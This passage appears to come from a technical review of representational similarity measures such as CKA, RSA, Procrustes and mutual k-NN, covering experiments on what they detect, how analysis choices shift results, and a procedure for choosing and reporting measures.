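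*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* tests the opposite inference, from similar representations to similar mechanisms. Its researchers trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra training objective pushed the hidden units to specialise in single digits. Both kinds were about 98.5% accurate. The researchers then compared each kind with the ordinary networks, using 20 seeds:

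| | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The fourth row, which compares how the units' response patterns relate to one another, shows a large change. The specialised networks also relied on more separate sets of units for different digits.

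This undermines the claim that two networks with a high CKA must use the same circuits. But the geometry of the inputs really was similar, as CKA indicated. Rotation-invariant measures ignore the roles of individual units by design, and the experiment didn't include soft matching, which takes those roles into account. The drop in accuracy on blurred digits was also small. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* concludes that its results limit the conclusions these measures can support but do not invalidate the measures.

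*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) makes a related argument about learning. Suppose two tasks use the same frozen activations, but one has the labels "yes" and "no" and the other "good" and "bad". For each input, the update to the output weights is the product of the activations a and the error e, which has one entry per possible label. The inner product of two updates is

(a·a′)(e·e′)

If each task's errors involve only its own two labels, e·e′ is 0, and training on one task doesn't change the other's output weights. But the activations are identical, so any measure that uses only activations must give this pair the same score as a task compared with itself.

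In an experiment with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the prompts stayed the same while the label words changed. Using the similarity of activations to choose which task to train on first gave the best choice 20% of the time, which is no better than chance. A method that also used the errors gave the best choice 66.7% of the time.

The result shows that one cannot predict transfer from activations alone without assuming something about the labels. The proof covers only the output weights of tasks that share a list of possible outputs. Activation-based measures were competitive on more natural changes of domain. The result does not count against using CKA to describe activations.

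### Do the checklist properties predict success?

No study appears to have checked whether the properties in the checklists of Huh and colleagues and of Yoon and colleagues predict success on these tests. Published results allow some indirect checks, and most of them suggest that the properties do not predict success.

Huh and colleagues' table has the same entries for CKA and SVCCA, but CKA separated model families with a d′ of 3.91 and SVCCA with only 1.02. Whether a measure uses second-order statistics doesn't predict its success either. CKA and CCA both depend only on covariances, yet their correlations with behaviour were 0.66 and 0.22. The effect of symmetry hasn't really been tested, because Bo and colleagues averaged the two directions of the asymmetric measures before scoring them.

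Whether a measure obeys the triangle inequality can't affect a test based on ranks. In the ReSi results for BERT, ResNet18 and a graph network, the angular and ordinary versions of Procrustes scored the same on every test.

ReSi tests invariance to scale more cleanly, because two of its Procrustes measures differ only in whether they first divide out the overall size of each representation. On output differences in a graph network, the version that removes size scored 0.63 and the other scored −0.18. But the version that keeps size was better at telling BERT models trained on random labels from those trained on true ones, scoring 0.86 against 0.49.

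The evidence on scope is also mixed, because the neighbour-based Jaccard measure did best for vision and the global CKA did best for language. The distinction between fitted and fixed measures has the most support, since more flexible maps separated model families less well, though these measures also differ in other ways. A direct test would change one property at a time, for instance by moving along the path from CCA to CKA while keeping the networks, inputs and preprocessing the same.

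## How should a comparative study choose and report its measures?

Yoon and colleagues applied the four measures in their checklist to photographs and captions from SugarCrepe, a dataset that pairs images with a correct caption and with a caption that contains an error. The error replaces a detail, swaps two details or adds a false one, so a caption about a dog chasing a red ball might mention a blue ball instead. For contrast, they also scored unrelated pairs, which combined the captions with images of white noise, or the photographs with text from *The Great Gatsby*. For the language model Gemma2 and the vision model DINOv2, with replaced details, the scores were:

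| Measure | True captions | Unrelated pairs | One detail wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, largest correlation | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| SVCCA | 0.432 | 0.100 | 0.403 |
| CKA | 0.286 | 0.020 | 0.293 |
| CKNNA | 0.209 | 0.006 | 0.194 |

All four measures separate the unrelated pairs from the rest, but none reliably separates true captions from wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues compared true and wrong captions twelve times, using four pairs of models and three kinds of error. CKA was higher for the true captions in five comparisons, higher for the wrong captions in four, and equal in three.

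CKNNA came closest to distinguishing true captions from wrong ones. When details were replaced or swapped, it was higher for the true captions in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the eighth, though the difference never exceeded 0.036. When details were added, it was higher for the wrong captions in three of four comparisons. The published scores have no margins of error, so differences this small could be noise. Still, CKNNA is the only local measure of the four, and scope is the only property in the checklist that relates to fine detail.

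The measures also disagree about which language model is closest to DINOv2. On the same true captions, Llama3.2 scores narrowly highest under CKA, at 0.447, while OLMo2 scores highest under SVCCA and CKNNA. CCA gives all three language models 0.94 or 0.95.

### Why a wrong detail hardly changes the score

CKA depends on relations across the whole set of captions, and one wrong word leaves most of them intact. A caption about a dog and a blue ball is still close to other captions about dogs and far from captions about kitchens. Suppose the errors move the captions' representations in ways unrelated to the images, and add 4% to the variance in every direction. A typical caption then moves by a fifth of its distance from the mean. In linear CKA, the covariances between images and text, XᵀY, stay the same, while the text's own covariances, YᵀY, grow by a factor of 1.04, so a score of 0.286 falls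 only to 0.275. If the errors instead spread over hundreds of directions in which captions otherwise hardly vary, the score remains 0.286 to three decimals.

Preprocessing may also have removed some of the difference, because Yoon and colleagues kept only 10 or 50 dimensions of each representation. The leading dimensions mostly carry broad content, such as the kind of scene, so details in the discarded dimensions may have been lost before any measure was applied.

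A more sensitive test compares each image with its own right and wrong captions, so whatever the captions share cancels out. This requires a fitted map, such as the autoencoders described earlier, which chose the right caption for 80.2% of the swapped details. But their training data included wrong captions, so the autoencoders may have learned to recognize them without using the image. With a training objective that left out the wrong captions, accuracy was 65.1% for replaced details, 58.3% for added ones and 57.4% for swapped ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The two models therefore seem to share some fine detail, but probably less than the 80.2% suggests.

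Shuffling the true captions among the photographs, as in the calibration described earlier, is a better baseline than using white noise and a novel, because it changes the pairing without changing the representations.

### How much the measure matters beside other choices

Measures tend to agree when the networks differ greatly. When Huh and colleagues scored 78 vision models, most measures had high rank correlations with one another, and every p-value was below 2.24 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵. The p-values alone don't show strong agreement, because a correlation of about 0.4 is enough to produce one that small if one treats the 3,003 pairs of models as independent. The models also ranged from an untrained network, through dozens of small ones, to very large ones trained on photographs, and almost any measure can tell such different models apart.

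Khaous and Wisniewski tested how much the agreement between similarity measures depends on the mix of models. Across all 27 representations in their vowel study, the rank correlations among RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes were between 0.94 and 0.97. Without the untrained networks and the image model, they fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. With the same models excluded, the correlation between RSA and Procrustes for English alone was only 0.64.

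They also measured how much other choices changed the lead of trained speech and audio models over plain spectral features. The next table gives each change as a percentage of the distance between an untrained network's score and a perfect match. On this scale, the lead was 9.4% with RSA, 8.7% with CKA and 6.7% with Procrustes, so changing the measure changed the lead by at most 2.7 percentage points.

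| Choice | Shift in the lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Which 14 of the 28 English vowel categories to compare | 10.7 |
| Minimum vowel length of 0 or 100 milliseconds | 8.6 |
| 28 English categories, or the same vowels merged into 12 | 8.3 |
| Euclidean or cosine distance for the acoustic layout | 7.2 |
| Each model's best layer, or one relative depth for all | 4.9 |
| 2 or 10 dimensions for Procrustes | 4.2 |
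| Mean or median within each category | 0.8 |

Only the choice of vowels and the choice of layer have 95% intervals that exclude zero. The figure of 0.146 in the first section comes from a harsher version of the vowel test, which compared one speech model with one set of spectral features on random sets of five English categories. The standard deviation of the results across sets fell from 0.144 with five categories to 0.047 with twelve and 0.023 with twenty.

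In Khaous and Wisniewski's study, merging the 28 English categories into 12 favoured the weak models. The six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average, and the six strongest gained 0.03. Reporting each model at its best layer favoured the deep models, and the researchers attribute 46% of the trained models' lead to this choice. The effect was larger on dSprites, a dataset of simple computer-generated shapes. One of three trained vision models matched the shapes' known properties better than raw pixels did when each model was reported at its best layer, but none did at a fixed relative depth.

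Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that what researchers compare matters more than the measure they use. Their evidence supports this for the size of a gap, but less so for rankings. When they ranked the trained and spectral representations using two random sets of fourteen English vowels, the rankings correlated at 0.84, whereas the rankings from RSA and Procrustes on the same vowels correlated at 0.64. The choice of vowels changed the ranking more than the choice of measure only with sets of five, where the correlation was 0.31. The three measures they used are also similar, since all are global and unaffected by rotations. The comparison did not include CCA or a neighbour-based measure.

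The choice of inputs matters for images as well. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlated the scores between each pair of datasets. The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset are usually relatively similar on another, but one dataset's scores explain only about 57% of the variance in another's. Scores on aircraft photographs and on medical images correlated weakly with scores on almost every other dataset. Changing the measure had less effect, since average scores from linear CKA correlated highly with those from RSA and from CKA with a narrow RBF kernel.

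Consistency across datasets also depended on how the models were trained. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest between image classifiers and models trained on images with text. These groups also differ in their training data, so the training objective may not be the only cause. The link between similarity and accuracy also varied by dataset. Models with similar representations had similar accuracy on datasets with a single subject, such as flowers, but many pairs of accurate models had low CKA on ImageNet. A study that uses only ImageNet should therefore limit its claims to ImageNet.

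### Choosing a measure after seeing its results

When measures disagree, a researcher can try several and report the most favourable. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) describes how this flexibility, combined with selective reporting, produces false positives and inflated effects in biomedical research. If eight measures were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 34%. Similarity measures are related to one another, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

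Huh and colleagues adopted mutual k-NN after CKA showed only a weak trend. They said so, gave a reason and published results for the other measures, so readers can judge the choice. But the trend they reported would be stronger evidence if they had chosen mutual k-NN in advance. A fairer test would use new models and new inputs.

A minP adjustment accounts for the search over measures. The researcher shuffles the data many times and, for each shuffle, computes a p-value under every measure and keeps the smallest. The result is significant at the 5% level if the smallest p-value from the real data is lower than 95% of those from the shuffles. Using p-values makes measures with different scales comparable.

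The claim determines what to shuffle in a permutation test. To test whether two networks have anything in common, researchers shuffle the order of one network's inputs. To test whether larger models agree more, they randomly reassign the size labels among the models.

Writing down the measure before computing any scores is simpler. Khaous and Wisniewski recorded ten predictions in advance. Five were wrong, four were partly right and one was not tested. Late in the project, they noticed that their group of self-supervised models included two supervised ones. They kept the group as registered, because changing it after seeing the results was the practice they were criticising.

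### One name for several measures

Naming a measure in advance doesn't always settle which calculation to run. Muttenthaler and colleagues use CKA as their example. Researchers estimate HSIC, the quantity inside CKA, in at least three ways, and some convert the result to a distance or an angle. For the four-point representations X and Y, with a linear kernel throughout, the possible values are:

| Version of linear CKA | Value for X and Y |
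|---|---|
| Usual estimate of HSIC | 0.62 |
| Unbiased estimate by Song and colleagues | 0.18 |
| Low-bias estimate by Lange and colleagues | 0.36 |
| Distance, 1 − CKA | 0.38 |
| Angle, arccosine of CKA | 52° |

The third estimate leaves out the diagonals of the two centred Gram matrices and takes the cosine between the remaining entries. The three estimates are nearly equal when there are thousands of inputs and the layers are narrow.

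*A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* collected implementations from code published with papers and tested whether those with the same name gave the same scores. All the discrepancies came from versions of CKA. A paper's code usually covers only a few versions, so readers often can't recompute one study's score with the version another study used.

Numerical precision can matter too. Khaous and Wisniewski at first computed cosine distances from numbers stored in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. In untrained networks, the smallest distances were around 10⁻⁶, so rounding determined their order and affected the rank-based RSA scores. Switching to double precision raised one score from 0.794 to 0.891, but it changed the scores at the layers they reported by at most 0.007.

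### A procedure for choosing

These steps put the criteria in an order that a study can follow before it computes any scores.

1. State the question. Name the networks, the inputs and the kind of likeness that matters, in a sentence that could turn out to be false. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) advises choosing a measure by the differences it has to distinguish, not by its popularity. Its own test favours measures that place models of the same family together, so a study of whether families are converging shouldn't rely on it.

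2. Derive the invariances. List the changes to a representation that would leave the answer the same, and look for a measure that ignores those changes and no others. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) does this by asking how far a model's outputs determine its representation. Output weights can undo any invertible linear map of the last layer, so the study uses a measure based on CCA. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* points out that the choice of invariances also implies a choice of which predictors may read the representation.

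3. Decide on direction and flexibility. If one network has to predict or contain the other, use a directional measure and report both directions. Otherwise use a symmetric one. Allow a fitted map only if the question allows it, and score the map on inputs that played no part in the fit.

4. Set the scope. Decide whether distant pairs of inputs matter. If the answer isn't clear, compute the score for several neighbourhood sizes.

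5. Check the cost and the null baseline. Use all the inputs if the computation allows it. Shuffle the pairing to find the chance level for each pair of models, and repeat any search over layers within each shuffle.

6. Add a second measure that differs on one criterion. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe two systems that carry the same two signals, one with 99% of its neurons devoted to the first signal and the other with 99% devoted to the second. Linear regression rates them as identical, while RSA rates them as very different. If all the neurons have equal variance and the signals are unrelated, the mean canonical correlation is 1 and linear CKA is 198/9,802, or 0.02. Together, the two scores show that the systems hold the same information but give it different weight. Adding RSA to CKA would tell the researcher much less, because the two are so closely related.

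7. Report every setting and every measure tried, including those that showed nothing.

### Two studies

A study might test whether larger language models more closely match a vision model in which scenes they represent as similar. Neither model is the reference, so the measure should be symmetric. For the reasons given in earlier sections, it should also ignore rotations and isotropic scaling, and it shouldn't fit a map from one model's representations to the other's.

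Mutual k-NN meets these conditions. With 20,000 image-caption pairs, the researcher could set k to 20, 200 and 2,000, which give chance levels of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Using the same relative depth in every model gives deep models no extra chances to score well. CKNNA at the same values of k is a suitable second measure, because it differs from mutual k-NN mainly in strictness.

To test the trend, the researcher shuffles the sizes within each family of language models. A family with three sizes has only six orderings, so its p-value can't be lower than 1/6. Three such families have 216 combined orderings, enough for a useful test. If mutual k-NN rises with size and CKNNA doesn't, the researcher should claim only that the models increasingly agree on which scenes are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that a rise in one score doesn't imply convergence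 in every aspect of geometry.

A study of whether an image model contains the information in a region of a monkey's visual cortex needs a different measure. The question is one-directional, because it doesn't matter if the model also represents things that the neurons don't. Linear regression from the model's units to each neuron suits this question, with a ridge penalty because there are usually more units than images. The researcher chooses the penalty and the layer on one set of images and computes R² on another. Refitting the regression after shuffling the images gives the chance level, and predicting the same neurons from a second monkey's neurons gives a reference for a good score.

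The second measure here is the reverse regression, from neurons to model units, with the same number of predictors as the first so that the two differ only in direction. A high forward score and a low reverse score would suggest that the model contains what the recorded neurons contain and more, though sparse recordings could produce the same gap.

Linear CKA would be a poor choice for this second study because it could give a low score to a model that captures everything in the neurons' activity but also has a lot of unrelated high-variance activity. In the first study, regression would be a poor choice, since it could give a high score to two models that differ greatly in which scenes they place close together.

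For the first study, a complete report would list the image-caption pairs and the rule for including them, the exact model versions, and the layer and pooling method used for each model. It would state whether the researcher centred, clipped or normalised the activations, and in what order. It would also give the distance used to find neighbours, the three values of k, the CKNNA formula, the numerical precision and the number of shuffles. Publishing the code and the uncalibrated scores would let others recompute the results with a different measure.
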